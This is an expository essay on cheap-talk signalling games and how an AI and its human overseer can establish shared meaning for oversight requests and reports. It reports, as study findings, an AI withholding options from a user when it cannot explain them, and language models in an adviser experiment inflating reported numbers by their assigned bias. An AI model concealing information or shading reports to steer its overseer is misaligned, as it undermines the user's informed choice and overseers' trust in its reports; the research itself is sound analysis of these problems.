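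In other games the inference is essential, so the players again have to choose a code. Garber and colleagues describe one in which the human and the AI each see a number, either 1 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely. The action earns 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. In one optimal pair of plans, the AI acts at once if it sees a 1 and defers if it sees a 2, while the human allows the action on a 1 and stops it on a 2. Swapping the numbers in both plans gives another optimal pair. Each pair averages 3/4, but if the AI follows one and the human the other, the average is 0. A human who learns nothing from being asked will always allow the action, for an average of 1/2. Treating deferral as a signal is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that both follow the same pair exceeds 2/3.

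Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how harm can result when the human doesn't treat a request for oversight as evidence. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grab from a high shelf when its sensors detect that a bracket is failing. The grab has an average payoff of 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the grab seems worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average. She would allow it even if the robot asked for oversight. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load will probably fall.

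If the operator and the robot both know that the robot asks only when there is a hazard, she knows to stop the grab when it asks, even if she didn't suspect a hazard beforehand. Without that understanding, she would intervene only if she already put the chance of a hazard above about 34%. Tong concludes that designers should make such requests credible, for example by keeping them rare.

An AI that can't make itself understood may also have a reason to hide things. In an example from *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Only the AI knows that some of them won't work with the user's other software. If it can't tell the user this, its best option is to remove those versions from the list. The paper proves that an AI with an unlimited channel to the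 human never needs to hide things in this way to convey what it knows. But the proof assumes that the human can reliably understand the AI's messages, and Emmons and colleagues expect that in practice the two will sometimes fail to understand each other.

Designers could instead reward deference directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five objectives, weighted so that deferring to the human always comes first. Another of the objectives is truthfulness, which depends on a fixed list of the situations in which each message is true. Such an AI defers no matter how little the human understands. In the File Deletion Game, this would prevent it from running legacy code on its own, but it would not make the user interpret its messages correctly. If the AI and the user had opposite codes, the average payoff would still be −3/2.

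Nayebi proves that an AI can satisfy the conditions for deference and still make the human worse off on average. To guarantee a benefit, he also assumes that the human is "vigilant", meaning that they stop the AI whenever its message and its actual policy imply that stopping is better. A human who has the code backwards is not vigilant in this sense, so the guarantee depends on the human understanding the messages.

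### What the model takes for granted

Garber and colleagues assume identical payoffs, a single round, a rational human, rules that are common knowledge and no penalty for asking. These assumptions favour communication. If the payoffs differed, for example, the human would have to worry about being misled as well as about misunderstanding.

Repetition could help, because people learn from outcomes. In Tong's example, 90% of hazardous grabs end in a dropped item or a toppled stack, and neither happens when the shelf is sound, so the operator would probably learn of the danger from the first accident. The robot could also ask, even though the operator will ignore the request this time, so that she knows about the hazard in later rounds. That works only if she knows that the robot asks only when there is a hazard, which again requires a shared code.

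The assumption of a rational human is also doubtful. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand tended to reason only one or two steps about each other. This is one of their reasons for studying a human who ignores the AI's choice to defer. They find that giving such a human more information can lower the payoff, which never happens in optimal play. (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, relax the assumption in another version, where the human is the sender and makes errors in stating preferences.)

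Common knowledge of the rules includes the payoffs and the odds, but not which code the other party has chosen. Emmons and colleagues note that a human who is unsure of an AI's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world if the probabilities they assign to the possible policies are accurate. Likewise, the user needs an accurate estimate of p, the probability that they share the AI's code. A user who is 99% sure of sharing the code, when the real chance is 80%, will act on the reports and get an average payoff of 1.3, although the pair could have averaged 7/4 without any messages.

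## Neologism-proofness: using a shared language to rule out babbling

In the File Deletion Game, the user has to estimate the chance that the AI means the same as the user does by "legacy" and "modern". Two people who both speak English, and know this about each other, rarely have that problem. The economist Joseph Farrell built a test for equilibria on this fact in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993). (He had introduced the idea in a working paper, *Credible neologisms in games of communication* (Farrell, 1985), so some of the replies appeared before the final article.)

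Farrell assumes that the sender and the receiver share a language in which the sender can make any claim about what it knows. The receiver then understands even an unexpected message, and only has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose an engineer has always ignored an AI system's messages and installed every update, and one day the AI sends "this update is unsafe". The engineer knows what this means in English. If both want to install safe updates and block unsafe ones, the AI has no reason to send this message about a safe update, so the engineer should believe it. If the engineer would believe it, the AI gains by sending it whenever an update is unsafe, so babbling is no longer stable.

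### Credible neologisms

Economists use the sender's *type* to mean what the sender knows, so the AI in this example has the type "safe" or "unsafe". A *neologism* is an unused message that literally means "my type is in K", where K can be any set of types.

The standard refinements fail because senders can choose randomly among equivalent messages so that every message is used, which would also leave no room for neologisms. Farrell assumes that a neologism is available for every set K and that senders don't randomize in this way. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, explain that such randomizing would be implausible if, for example, senders preferred short and simple messages.

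Baliga and Sjöström (2006), in *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, state the test formally. Let u\*(t) be the sender's payoff in the equilibrium when its type is t, and let u(a, t) be its payoff if the receiver takes action a. Let a(K) be the best action for a receiver who knows only that the type is in K. (Such a receiver gives zero probability to types outside K and scales up the prior probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1.) The neologism "my type is in K" is *credible* if

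- u(a(K), t) > u\*(t) for every type t in K, and
- u(a(K), t) ≤ u\*(t) for every type t outside K.

A neologism is credible against an equilibrium if the types that would gain from the receiver believing it are exactly the types it names. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no neologism is credible against it.

Blume and colleagues illustrate the test with a game that has two equally likely types and a safe third action. The sender and the receiver get the same payoffs:

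| Type | Action a1 | Action a2 | Action a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| t2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

A receiver who ignores messages takes a3, which always pays 2, while a1 and a2 average 1.5. A receiver who believed the neologism "my type is t1" would take a1. Type t1 would then get 3 instead of 2, and type t2 would get 0 instead of 2, so the neologism is credible and the babbling equilibrium fails the test. Full communication passes because both types already get 3 and neither could gain from a new message.

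The test works in every game of common interest with finitely many types and actions, leaving aside ties between the receiver's best actions. Take any equilibrium in which some type gets less than its highest possible payoff. For each action, add up the gains of the types that would prefer it to what they get in the equilibrium, weighting each gain by the type's probability. Pick the action with the largest total, and let K be the set of types that gain from it.

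A receiver who believes "my type is in K" can't do better than this action. If another action had a higher average payoff for the types in K, its total would have been larger. So exactly the types in K gain, and the neologism is credible. The only neologism-proof equilibria are therefore those in which the receiver always takes the best action for the state, and at least one exists if there are enough messages.

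The sexton could therefore upset the dark-belfry equilibrium by shouting "they are coming by land" from the steeple. Hanging one lantern wouldn't upset it, because a lantern has no literal meaning.

### When no equilibrium passes

The test has problems when interests differ. Blume and colleagues call the following game "Mimic". Each cell lists the sender's payoff first, and the types are again equally likely.

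| Type | Action a1 | Action a2 | Action a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| t2 | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The receiver's payoffs are the same as before, but type t2 no longer wants the receiver to identify it. If the two types sent different messages, the receiver would respond to t2's message with a2. Type t2 would then get −1, but could get 1 by sending t1's message. In fact, the receiver takes a3 in every equilibrium of this game.

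Yet "my type is t1" is a credible neologism, because type t1 would get 3 instead of 2 and type t2 would get 1 instead of 2. The test therefore rejects the only equilibrium outcome and leaves no prediction. In Crawford and Sobel's model of partly opposed interests, the test also rejects every equilibrium whenever an informative one exists.

The reasoning behind the test has a gap here. Type t2 is supposed to prefer keeping quiet, because it gets 2 when the receiver takes a3. But if the receiver expects t1 to identify itself, it will infer t2 from silence and take a2. Type t2 then gets −1 by keeping quiet and 1 by claiming to be t1, so it also claims to be t1. The claim no longer distinguishes the types, so the receiver goes back to a3.

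This is known as the Stiglitz critique, because Joseph Stiglitz raised the same objection to the intuitive criterion. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* explains it using Spence's model of education. Suppose one worker in ten has a productivity of 1 and the rest have a productivity of 2. If nobody studies, employers pay everyone the average, 1.9. Suppose also that a short course costs an able worker 0.075 and a less able one 0.15. If employers treated the course as proof of ability and paid 2 to those who took it, able workers would net 1.925, while less able workers would net 1.85 and prefer their current 1.9. The intuitive criterion therefore rejects the equilibrium in which nobody studies. But once able workers take the course, employers will pay only 1 to anyone who hasn't, so the less able will take it too. The wage then falls back to 1.9, and able workers net 1.825, less than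 they had at the start.

The critique seems logically right, but it assumes that both parties think several steps ahead. Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle ran a laboratory experiment with incentives like those in Mimic, and they reported that the outcome in which t1 successfully identified itself was remarkably stable, even though it is not an equilibrium. The neologism predicted those participants' behaviour better than the equilibrium it upset did.

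Mimic does have an informative equilibrium if the channel is unreliable. In an example that Blume and colleagues adapt from Roger Myerson, the sender can release a messenger pigeon that arrives half the time. Type t1 releases it and t2 doesn't. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver takes a1. If it doesn't, the sender could still be t1, so the receiver puts the probability of t2 at only 2/3. This makes a3 as good as a2, so a3 is still a best response. Type t2 gets 2 by not releasing the pigeon and would average only 1.5 by releasing it, so it has no reason to imitate t1. Each party's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.25.

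### Proposed repairs

All the types that use a neologism get the same response. *Refining Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Matthews, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1990; journal version 1991) lets the sender say more. It considers *announcements*, which also describe what each of several types would say, so the types can depart from an equilibrium together while the receiver still tells them apart. In Baliga and Sjöström's illustration, a sender states that its type is a or b, that it would say which in either case, and that it is in fact a. Matthews and colleagues propose three criteria of this kind, each stricter than the next. Announcements do not solve the problem of missing predictions. Chen and colleagues note that in Crawford and Sobel's leading example, announcement-proofness also rejects every equilibrium whenever there are several possible outcomes.

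Matthew Rabin took a more cautious approach in *Communication between rational agents* (1990). His concept, *credible message rationalizability*, assumes a rich language, rational players, and senders who tell the truth when that is consistent with their incentives, but it does not assume that the players are in equilibrium. As Blume explains, one way for a message to be credible in Rabin's sense is for the receiver's belief in it to give every type it names its highest possible payoff and every other type its lowest.

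In the game of common interest above, "my type is t1" meets this condition, because t1 would get 3 and t2 would get 0. In Mimic it doesn't, because t2 would get 1, which is more than its minimum of −1. Blume examines a game in which both players rank the outcomes as they do in Mimic, and finds no credible messages in Rabin's sense. The concept thus avoids the mistake that Stiglitz identified, but it often rules out little. According to Chen and colleagues, it eliminates no equilibria in Crawford and Sobel's leading example.

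*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* instead compares whole equilibria. Suppose workers have a productivity of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 35%, 20% and 45%. In one equilibrium nobody studies and everyone earns 2.1. In another, the two abler types study, and after costs the ablest get 2.13 and the middle type gets 1.85. The ablest workers prefer the second equilibrium and the middle type prefers the first. But if the ablest study, employers will pay only 1.36 to those who don't, so the middle type does better by studying too. The second equilibrium is *more persuasive* than the first because some type strictly prefers it, and any reluctant types that must change their behaviour would do so once the others had.

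By this standard, full communication is more persuasive than babbling in the game of common interest, because both types prefer it. In Mimic, the only equilibrium outcome meets the standard because there is no other outcome to compare it with. The criterion can fail to give an answer, because equilibria can form a cycle in which each is more persuasive than the next. It also doesn't distinguish between codes with the same payoffs, because it doesn't use what the words mean outside the game.

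Baliga and Sjöström question a different assumption, that the receiver hears one message and then acts. A receiver who can't commit to stop asking may learn less. Their example has three equally likely types:

| Type | Action A | Action B | Action C | Action D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4, 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| b | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| c | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 1, 3 | −1, −1 |

With a single message, there is a neologism-proof equilibrium in which a and b send the same message and c sends another. The receiver takes D after the first message and C after the second, for an average payoff of 11/3. But a receiver who has ruled out c will want to ask whether the type is a or b. Both types would answer, since they would get 4 instead of 2. Type c, expecting the question, would then pretend to be one of them to get 3 instead of 1. The informative equilibrium breaks down, and the receiver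 learns nothing and averages 3. In another of their examples, the chance to ask again instead makes full revelation possible.

Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, study senders who may have evidence to show and whose preferences don't depend on their type. In their model, groups of types can announce a joint departure from an equilibrium, and can use several messages to do so, including messages already in use. The paper identifies several conditions that guarantee that some equilibrium survives, but without such conditions there may again be no equilibrium that survives.

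These repairs are unnecessary when the sender and the receiver have identical payoffs, because at least one equilibrium then always passes Farrell's original test, and no equilibrium that passes wastes information. The repairs matter for an AI and an overseer to the extent that the two want different things.

### The test in the laboratory

Lai and Lim tested neologism-proofness with 292 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In each round, a computer drew a number from 1 to 100. The sender's type was s if the number was above 50 and t otherwise. The receiver then chose one of three actions in one of two games:

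| Game and type | Action L | Action C | Action R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, type s | 30, 20 | 20, 30 | 0, 8 |
| Game 1, type t | 30, 20 | 8, 0 | 20, 30 |
| Game 2, type s | 50, 20 | 20, 30 | 0, 8 |
| Game 2, type t | 10, 20 | 8, 0 | 20, 30 |

The receiver's best choice is L without any information about the sender's type, C if the type is known to be s, and R if it is known to be t. In both games, the sender averages 30 if the receiver learns nothing and 20 if the receiver learns the type, while the receiver averages 20 and 30 respectively. The design therefore gave senders the same average incentive to conceal their type in both games.

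Some groups could send only two messages, that the number was above 50 or that it wasn't. Others could also send "I won't tell you". In Game 1, this third message is a credible neologism against full revelation, because both types would get 30 instead of 20 if the receiver responded with L. In Game 2 it isn't, because type s would gain but type t would get 10 instead of 20. The test therefore predicts that adding the message will reduce communication in Game 1 but not in Game 2.

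Each of the four conditions had four groups of ten people, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. The table shows how often the sender told the truth and the receiver acted on it.

| Game | Two messages | With "I won't tell you" |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 (credible neologism) | 66% | 21% |
| Game 2 (neologism not credible) | 55% | 39% |

The large drop in Game 1 was statistically significant, and so was the difference between the two games when the third message was available. The smaller drop in Game 2 was not significant, but with only four groups in each condition, the test could easily have missed a real effect. If we count every correct action, whatever words the sender used, the figures for Game 2 are 55% and 51%.

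The senders' choices also partly followed the theory. In Game 1, both types sent "I won't tell you" 45% of the time. In Game 2, type s sent it 58% of the time and type t 31%. It makes sense that type s used it more, but the theory gives type t no reason to use it at all. Receivers seem to have understood the difference. In Game 2, adding the third message made them more likely to choose C after a sender claimed to be type s (80%, up from 62%), presumably because a type s sender who wanted to hide now had another way to hide.

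The credible neologism disrupted full revelation without producing the outcome senders preferred. Senders in Game 1 averaged 19.48 points with the third message and 19.75 without it, far below the 30 they would have earned if receivers had always chosen L. Misunderstandings became more common. When the type was s, for instance, receivers chose R, the action for type t, 34% of the time, up from 16%. A credible neologism can show that an equilibrium is fragile without showing that people will settle on something better.

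Lai and Lim also ran versions in which the messages had no meaning at the start. Groups of four played 20 rounds with only a dollar sign and a percent sign as messages, then another 20 in which senders could also use an ampersand. Farrell had suggested that his test could also apply to meanings that evolve. If the first two symbols had come to stand for the two types, receivers might at first treat the new one as uninformative and choose L. Both types would then want to use it in Game 1, and it would come to mean "I could be either", but only type s would want to use it in Game 2.

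The first two symbols acquired distinct meanings in 6 of the 12 groups playing Game 1 and in 9 of the 12 playing Game 2. The ampersand came to mean "either type" in 3 of those 6 groups for Game 1 and 1 of those 9 for Game 2. This difference is in the predicted direction, but one at least as large in that direction would occur about one time in seven if the choice of game had no effect.

In a control condition, nine more groups played Game 1 with "my type is s" as the third message. The first two symbols acquired distinct meanings in seven of these groups. The third message never came to mean "either type", so adding a message was not enough by itself to produce this meaning.

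The effect on communication was small. In Game 1, receivers took the right action 49% of the time before the ampersand appeared and 45% afterwards. In Game 2, the figure rose from 53% to 56%. Neither change was statistically significant. The test clearly affected behaviour only when participants began with a common language, the case Farrell mainly had in mind.

### Which words, and whose language

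When only two messages were available, Lai and Lim's senders mostly used them literally. Only about one plan in twenty reversed them, sending "my type is t" for type s and "my type is s" for type t. Neologism-proofness doesn't explain why senders favored the literal meanings. Blume and colleagues point out that in the game of common interest, an equilibrium passes the test even if type t1 says "my type is t2", type t2 says "my type is t1" and the receiver interprets them correctly. Both types get 3, so no new message could improve on it. The receiver in such an equilibrium would still take any new message literally, despite reading the two existing ones in reverse.

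The test therefore narrows down outcomes but not codes, so an AI and an engineer could still end up using opposite codes. Ruling out the reversed code takes a further assumption about how people use words. Blume, for instance, proposes that the sender starts from the words' ordinary meaning and reasons step by step from there.

Farrell's argument also requires the receiver to be fairly sure what the new sentence means. In the game of common interest, suppose the receiver thinks that "my type is t1" has its ordinary English meaning with probability q and the opposite meaning otherwise. Taking a1 then yields 3q on average, while a3 always yields 2, so the receiver should act on the sentence only if q is above 2/3. If q is between 1/3 and 2/3, the receiver should keep taking a3, and babbling survives even though both parties want the same thing. Two fluent English speakers can safely assume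 that q is close to 1. To rely on the same argument, an engineer would need evidence of how the AI system uses the sentence.

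## Shared word order, honesty and small lying costs as anchors

Neologism-proofness rules out babbling but not a reversed code, in which "safe" means unsafe and vice versa. Other approaches assume more about the parties, for instance that they rank messages in the same order or that the sender dislikes lying.

### Messages with an order

Gordon and colleagues assume that messages come in an order both parties know, such as "low", "medium" and "high". A sender's strategy is *monotonic* if the sender never uses a lower message for a higher state, and a receiver's is monotonic if the receiver never takes a lower action after a higher message. They also assume it is common knowledge that both parties will use monotonic strategies.

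Take the earlier two-state game, in which both parties get 2 for the right action and 0 otherwise. Count unsafe as higher than safe, and blocking as higher than installing. Reporting in reverse and reading in reverse then break the order, and removing them shrinks the table of average payoffs from four rows and columns to three:

| AI's strategy | Engineer always installs | Engineer reads messages straight | Engineer always blocks |
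|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends "safe" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports straight | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Always sends "unsafe" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reporting straight now weakly dominates the AI's other strategies, because it never does worse, and it does better if the engineer reads straight. Reading straight dominates the engineer's other strategies in the same way. Deleting the dominated strategies leaves only straight reporting with straight reading, which is the cell with a 2.

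Neither step is enough alone. In the full table, reporting straight does not dominate any other strategy, because the engineer might read the reports in reverse. In the smaller table, the four corners are still equilibria.

With more states, the argument also needs a rule about unused messages. Suppose an update's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the engineer chooses a level of precaution on the same scale. Both parties lose the square of the gap between the two numbers. The AI starts by sending "medium" whatever the risk, so the engineer chooses 50.

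Gordon and colleagues require the receiver to attribute an unused message to a state on the border between those where the sender uses lower messages and those where it uses higher ones. Here the engineer must attribute "low" to a risk of 0 and "high" to a risk of 100, and so would respond with 0 and 100. The AI then does better to send "low" for risks below 25 and "high" for risks above 75. The engineer's best responses become 12.5, 50 and 87.5, and the AI moves its cut-offs to 31.25 and 68.75. They keep adjusting until each word covers a third of the scale.

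Gordon and colleagues prove a similar result for a sender who wants somewhat higher actions than the receiver does. If there are enough messages and preferences meet a technical condition, the parties' successive best responses lead to the most informative equilibrium from any starting point. The sender also ends up exaggerating, so if there are five words but only three can carry information, it uses the top three.

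Assuming a shared order settles most of what the messages mean, because only one of the n! perfect codes for n states and n messages is monotonic. The assumption is reasonable for quantities such as risk, but less so for the lanterns of Old North Church. One lantern is fewer than two, but "by land" is not lower than "by sea" until somebody ranks them. People can also disagree about which way a scale runs, since "priority 1" is the most urgent level in some systems and the least urgent in others. If an AI and an engineer made opposite assumptions about the direction, they would use opposite codes even though each respected the order as they understood it.

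### Starting from the literal language

Blume represents a language as a list of the actions that messages literally request, and imagines a sender who starts from that list to work out what to say. The sender first finds its best messages for a receiver who does what it is told. It then works out the receiver's best reply to those messages, its own best reply to that, and so on, setting aside the messages it no longer uses at each step. When the process settles, the sender restores those messages, with responses that give it no reason to use them. Blume calls the result a *language equilibrium*.

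When interests coincide, the process typically settles at once. The sender asks for the action that is best in the actual state, and the receiver has no reason to do anything else. In this example of Blume's, it takes longer because the parties want different things. The two types are equally likely, and each cell lists the sender's payoff first:

| Type | Action a1 | Action a2 | Action a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
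| t1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| t2 | 0, 0 | −1, 3 | 1, 2 |

1. If the receiver obeys literally, type t1 says "do a1" and type t2 says "do a3". Neither says "do a2", so the sender sets that message aside.
2. The receiver infers the type from the message and responds to "do a1" with a1, but to "do a3" with a2.
3. Type t2 would now get −1 by saying "do a3" and 0 by saying "do a1", so it says "do a1" as well.
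4. The receiver learns nothing from a message that both types send, and takes a3.

The receiver takes a3 in every equilibrium of this game, so no method could have produced communication. But Blume's procedure also predicts which words the sender will use. Farrell's test rejects every equilibrium here, as it does in Mimic.

Blume proves that if the parties have a common interest and share a language that can request every action, every language equilibrium gives them the highest possible payoff. In these equilibria, the receiver also does what each message literally requests. This excludes the reversed code, which neologism-proofness could not exclude.

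The result depends on the parties sharing the language and knowing that they do. If the sender thinks every possible translation of its words is equally likely, it expects the same payoff from every message, and the procedure has it send one message in all states. This can happen even when the receiver knows the translation. Suppose both parties get 1 for a1 in state t1, 2 for a2 in state t2, and 0 otherwise. There is an even chance that the sender's two messages reach the receiver swapped, and only the receiver knows whether they do. If the sender used a different message in each state, the receiver would always understand, and they would average 1.5. But the sender expects the same payoff from either message, and Blume assumes that an indifferent sender uses as few messages as possible. It can therefore send the same message every time, in which case the receiver always takes a2 and they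 average 1.

That outcome depends on how the sender breaks ties, since the sender would lose nothing by varying its message. Still, the outcome suggests that an engineer who has deciphered an AI's reports may learn little from them if the AI has no idea how the engineer will read them.

Where interests differ, a small risk of misunderstanding can be enough to stop communication. In another of Blume's examples, the receiver gets 10 for the right action, 0 for the wrong one and 9 for playing safe. The sender gets 10, 9 and 0 for the same outcomes, so above all it wants to keep the receiver from playing safe. Suppose the receiver sometimes hears "do a2" whatever the sender says. If the chance of this is above 1/9, the receiver plays safe on hearing "do a2". The sender type that wants a2 then says "do a1" to avoid that response, and the receiver ends up playing safe after every message.

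Starting from literal meaning can also miss the best outcome. In one of Blume's games, the only efficient equilibrium requires a sender who wants one action to use the words for another. His procedure, which starts from literal meaning, leads to babbling instead.

### A preference for honesty

A dislike of lying also ties words to their literal meanings. Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, Meaning and Games*, study the weakest form of this dislike, in which people care about honesty only when two options give them exactly the same payoff. In their model, messages concern what the speaker intends to do, not a fact only the speaker knows.

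The main example comes from Robert Aumann. Two players each choose c or d. They get 9 each if both choose c and 7 each if both choose d. If they choose differently, the one who chose c gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each player wants the other to choose c, whatever his own plan, so Aumann argued that a promise to choose c tells the other player nothing.

If players prefer honesty when payoffs tie, no equilibrium has both players saying "I will play c" and then playing d, because either could honestly say "I will play d" without losing anything. Demichelis and Weibull assume that the language has such a message for every action and one that promises nothing. They show that no equilibrium can then use every message, which rules out babbling in which players send all the messages and ignore them.

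The worse outcome, in which both play d, is still an equilibrium, because both can say that they promise nothing. Demichelis and Weibull eliminate it with an evolutionary argument. Since some message is always unused, how people would respond to it can drift without affecting anyone's payoff. A small group can eventually use it to recognize one another and play c together, earning 9 while everyone else earns 7. Only the outcome with the highest payoff is stable against such groups.

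Lies can still persist. Both players might say "I will play d" and then play c, while planning to play d if the other says "I will play c". Honesty would then lower each player's payoff by at least 1, because a player who says "I will play d" and does so gets 8 instead of 9. Demichelis and Weibull compare this to two friends who jokingly agree to meet at the bad restaurant, each knowing that both will go to the good one.

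The evolutionary result is fragile. *Language, Meaning, and Games* (Heller 2014), a comment on the earlier paper, considers a game with three actions. If both players choose the same action, each gets a payoff of 3, 2 or 1, depending on the action. Otherwise they get nothing. Suppose everyone picks one of four messages at random. Two players who send the same message then play the action worth 1, and two who send different messages play the action worth 2. The average payoff is 7/4, well below 3, but without lying costs this behaviour is stable, because if one message became more common, its users would meet one another more often and do worse.

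A preference that only breaks ties upsets this arrangement, because people would abandon any message that involved more lying than another with the same payoff. If lying instead has a small cost that people weigh against their other gains, they send the messages that involve more lying slightly less often. Those who do send them are then less likely to meet someone using the same message, which offsets the cost and keeps the poor outcome stable. Heller adds that an equally slight dislike of hard-to-pronounce words would have produced the original result. The result therefore depends more on how the preference breaks ties than on honesty.

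### What a cost of lying leaves open

In *Meaningful Talk*, Streb and Torrens (2015) raise a more basic objection, using a game about facts. The sender is on the left or on the right with equal probability, and the receiver chooses which side to go to. Both get 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. A false statement lowers the sender's payoff by a tiny amount, ε.

This cost eliminates babbling but not the reversed code. If the receiver ignored every message, the sender would tell the truth to avoid the cost, and the receiver should then listen. In the reversed code, the receiver takes "right" to mean left, so a sender on the left gets 1 − ε by saying "right". Telling the truth would send the receiver to the wrong place and leave the sender with 0. The sender would switch to the truth only if the lying cost exceeded 1, the whole value of meeting.

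A small cost of lying can make messages informative without determining what they mean. Streb and Torrens give the example of a car advertisement that scrambles the digits of the seller's phone number. Many ways of scrambling the number would be equilibria if buyers knew how to unscramble it, but ordinary readers don't.

Their remedy is to model the receiver's understanding. The receiver can understand a message only if both parties use a common language, and then decides whether to trust its literal meaning. This rules out the reversed code, but babbling becomes possible again because the receiver may trust nothing. To deal with that, they let the sender choose the equilibrium if all its types would agree to the choice. The remedy is plausible for a buyer and a seller who grew up speaking the same language, but it assumes a common language, which is in doubt between an engineer and an AI.

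Lying costs have a different effect when interests conflict. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies a sender who wants the receiver to think its type is higher than it is, and whose lying cost grows with the size of the lie. In the equilibria the paper analyses, almost every type exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so a sender who told the truth would be taken for a lower type. The lower types still reveal themselves, because each makes a different inflated claim. The higher types make the same claims as one another because the scale limits how far they can exaggerate, so communication is incomplete however large the lying costs are.

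Reports come close to the truth as the cost of lying grows, while exaggeration becomes extreme and more types pool as the cost shrinks. In a related model that also requires strategies to respect an order, Chen and colleagues find that vanishing lying costs select the most informative equilibrium under Crawford and Sobel's regularity condition. Gordon and colleagues select the same equilibrium without any lying cost, so the order requirement also accounts for much of the result in Chen and colleagues' model.

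### Anchors that the receiver cannot see

Kartik measures a lie by its distance from the truth, or from another reference point that the receiver could work out from the truth. But the sender's reference point is often private. For example, a financial analyst may have to justify a price target using a valuation model that clients never see. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) calls such a reference point an *anchor* and assumes that a report costs the sender more the further it is from the anchor.

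Bertomeu shows that communication can approach full revelation as this cost falls, even though a cost of zero turns the reports into cheap talk. In his simplest case, the state follows a normal distribution with mean 0. Let its variance be 1, and let the anchor equal the state plus independent noise, also with variance 1. The receiver wants an action equal to the state, and the sender wants one higher by a fixed bias d. If the report is r and the anchor is b, the sender's cost is (c/2)(r − b)².

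The receiver's action is then αr plus a constant, where α is the positive solution of

α² + (2c − 1)α − c = 0.

The state affects the report 1 + α/c times as strongly as the noise does, and this ratio determines how uncertain the receiver remains.

| Reporting cost c | Effect of state relative to noise | Share of uncertainty remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
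| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01% |

When the cost is high, the sender's report stays close to the anchor, including its noise. When the cost is low, the sender moves the report further from the anchor to steer the receiver's action. Because the action the sender wants depends on the state, the report then reflects more of the state and less of the noise. In Bertomeu's more general result, the sender spreads its reports over an ever wider scale, which makes the noise negligible by comparison.

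Babbling can't be an equilibrium in this example if the lying cost is positive. If the receiver ignored reports, the sender would report the anchor. That report is informative, so the receiver should pay attention to it. If the cost is zero, the sender has no reason to report the anchor, and babbling can be an equilibrium.

Communication of this kind can leave a biased sender worse off than babbling. If d is 0.5, lowering the lying cost c from 1 to 0.01 raises the average exaggeration from 0.3 to about 50 and the sender's average reporting cost from 0.1 to about 12. If d is 0, the average reporting cost approaches 0 as c does.

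Bertomeu considers only equilibria in which the receiver takes a higher action after a higher report. This restriction is essential because the equation for α also has a negative solution, where higher reports lead to lower actions. In that equilibrium, 72% of the uncertainty remains at a cost of 1, and 99% remains at a cost of 0.1. The anchor pulls the report up as the state rises, while the reversed code pushes it down. At low costs the two effects nearly cancel, and communication returns to babbling as the cost approaches zero. A private anchor therefore requires a shared sense of which reports are high and which are low, much as Gordon and colleagues' messages do.

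Bertomeu's general result further assumes that suitable equilibria exist and that the receiver's responses behave smoothly as the cost falls. He also finds that when interests are closely aligned, both parties prefer plain cheap talk to cheap talk combined with anchored reports, though this assumes they have already settled on an informative way of using cheap talk.

### Language models as advisers

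Honesty might be a stronger anchor for AI systems than for people, since developers train many of them to be honest. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in nearly 40,000 trials. A model got a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver whose best action was that number. According to the model's instructions, its own payoff was highest if the receiver's action exceeded the number by a stated amount (the bias).

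The benchmark is Crawford and Sobel's theory. In its most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the number, and a larger bias means fewer intervals. The information scale runs from 0, for babbling, to 1, for full revelation. The last column averages all the models except Llama-3.3-70B, whose replies broke the format rules too often.

| Bias | Intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
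|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the theory allows. People in laboratory experiments also tend to reveal more than it predicts. The models reported the number exactly when they had no bias, but they weren't literally truthful when they had one, typically reporting the number plus the bias. Instructions that stressed honesty produced much the same results as instructions that stressed the model's own payoff.

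This pattern fits Blume's starting point better than it fits a preference for honesty. A sender who expects the receiver to take numbers literally should ask for the action it wants, which is the true number plus the bias, while an honest sender would report the true number. The models seem to have taken only the first step of Blume's procedure.

The models also didn't pass up a profitable deception. The receiver was a statistical procedure that the researchers had fitted to the models' messages and the true numbers, so it learned to subtract the bias. As a result, with a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss was about 0.014 if it revealed everything and 0.050 if it named only the equilibrium interval. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore caution that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would reduce the sender's loss.

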